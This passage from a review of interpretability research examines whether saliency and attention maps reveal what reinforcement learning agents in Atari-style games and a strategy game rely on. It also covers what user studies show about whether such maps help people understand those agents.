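QR-DQN is the clearest case of a failure that doesn't show up in the reward. It scored about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO, so the three would look equally good by score alone. DQN scored only about 200, so its weakness was less surprising.

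The researchers traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly learn from. Increasing its size raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers scored about as well and coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Designers can therefore influence what these agents attend to by changing the buffer size.

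The researchers also built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, the second ball didn't affect reward, yet the agents continued to attend to it. In another, the agent earned a point every time it hit the second ball, and its attention shifted to that ball from the one that decides the game. The researchers then gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball they attended to more, and those trained with a second ball that didn't affect reward still sometimes went for it.

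The third case is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press the button whose colour matched a display, and the agent relied more on its sense of the arm's position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. When they trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 cm, the agents attended more to the buttons. But they scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so they had barely learned the task. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones, but the researchers don't report doing this.

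The method needs a list of objects in advance, so it can't discover that an agent relies on something nobody listed. It also deals poorly with relations such as distance and speed. In the Pong experiments, the three other saliency methods placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which the normal profile leaves out. The main patterns still appeared with those methods.

In Breakout, the attention profile was mainly useful for choosing which of many possible changes to try. For an agent with built-in attention, adding up the attention weights on each object would give a similar profile with almost no extra computation.

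### Whether the maps help people

An accurate map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Several studies have shown maps to people and measured the effect.

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two Breakout agents, one that relied on hint pixels and a control agent that had to learn the game. The students watched videos of both agents without saliency maps, answered questions, then watched the same videos with the maps. Asked which agent had the more robust strategy, they answered:

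| | Control agent | Hint-reading agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| With maps | 18 | 8 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 of the 31 students also identified the hint pixels as the main thing the cheating agent used. But every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may come from watching the videos again, and there was no separate group to rule this out. Even with such an obvious cue, 13 students still did not choose the control agent.

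Matching a map to the right behaviour is harder. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants watched a clip of Pacman and judged whether a set of object saliency maps belonged to it. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. If half of the maps matched, guessing would give 50%. Participants evidently improved with practice, but they would often have accepted a map that didn't belong to the clip.

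### Four groups and a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw what it did. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

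One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with reward bars, and a fourth saw the game with both maps and bars. The reward bars break down the agent's predicted future score into parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. The saliency maps were made by changing one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's predictions changed.

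People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The descriptions from everyone who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also differed significantly from those of everyone who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Reward bars and saliency maps helped participants notice different things. The agent's value estimates wrongly predicted penalties for attacking friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen the saliency maps. The flaw was probably easier to find with the bars because a saliency map shows which parts of the input the agent is sensitive to, but not whether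 it predicts a good or bad outcome there.

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On some decisions where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. Some participants with both explanations said they had too much information, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

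Anderson and colleagues told participants that the maps were like where the AI's eyeballs fall. This comparison is easy to understand, but it describes a map of sensitivity as if it were a gaze. It would be almost literally true for an agent with a movable retina, though it is unknown whether this would make people's conclusions more accurate or just more confident.

### Which moments to show

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether saliency maps help more than a good choice of clips. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards: one with the normal reward, one that earned points only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups.

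Two groups saw randomly chosen clips. The other two saw clips of important moments, which an algorithm selected by the large gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlights.

Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, with points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones. They also described each agent's strategy and, in three comparisons, chose the agent they would rather have play on their behalf:

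| Clips | Maps | Points for picking objects | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing important moments helped a lot, but adding maps did not significantly improve results on either task. The change closest to significance was the rise from 54% to 65% when maps were added to random clips (p = 0.062). Descriptions of the agents' strategies also improved slightly when maps were added to the important moments (p = 0.088), mostly because more people noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman.

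The maps may even have lowered scores in one case. With random clips, participants who saw the maps earned half as many points for picking objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and found p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given roughly p = 0.04. They did not plan that test, and one such result among several could be chance.

They offer some reasons why the maps did so little. The highlights were hard to follow in a moving video, and fewer than a third of the participants' justifications mentioned them. In a pilot study, some people gave higher ratings to an agent that had not yet learned what was important, because its attention was spread out and it seemed to consider more information.

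Before the study, Huber and colleagues randomised the network layer by layer to see whether the maps changed. The maps depended on what the network had learned, but too little on the final layers, which turn features into a choice of action. Such a map can show what the agent responds to in general, but is poorly suited to explaining why the agent went left rather than right.

### Maps that people call helpful

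*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionMask, a method for making maps that explain an agent's actions. It trains a separate network to draw one mask for each action available to an already trained agent. The agent should still choose the same action when it sees only what that action's mask reveals, and should have no preference among actions when it sees only the rest of the frame.

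The masks did well on the first requirement. In Seaquest, agents that saw only the region selected by the mask chose the same action 99.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% when the region came from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The figures for Super Mario Bros. were 95.9% and 16.9%. In one example, Mario moved left to avoid a piranha plant, and erasing the plant made him jump right instead.

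That is stronger evidence than a sensible-looking picture, because the researchers changed the input and the action changed with it. But the training rewards any mask that produces the right action, so an unusual mask shape could in principle push the agent towards an action regardless of what the mask reveals.

In the VisionMask user study, Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine examples, each with a frame, an action and a map, and asked whether the map helped them understand the decision. More than 89% said it did. Zuo and colleagues conclude that VisionMask significantly improves human understanding, but they measured only whether people felt the maps helped. They describe no group without maps and no task that would reveal a misunderstanding. In the Pacman study, where participants had to use their maps to answer questions, they did little better with maps than without.

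### The missing study

None of these five studies, nor the earlier user studies that Huber and colleagues review, used an agent with built-in attention. Designers of bottleneck agents have mostly judged the agents' attention maps by looking at them. It's therefore uncertain whether a bottleneck makes an agent easier for people to understand, even though that is much of the reason for building one.

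The existing studies suggest a way to test whether an attention map helps people predict what an agent will do. One group could watch the ten-patch racing agent with its real patches marked, another with no marks, and a third with patches recorded from a different race. All three would then predict what the car does when a second lane appears beside the road. If the first group predicted better than the second, the map would have helped. The third group's predictions would show whether a wrong map misleads people, which matters because they may well not notice the error.
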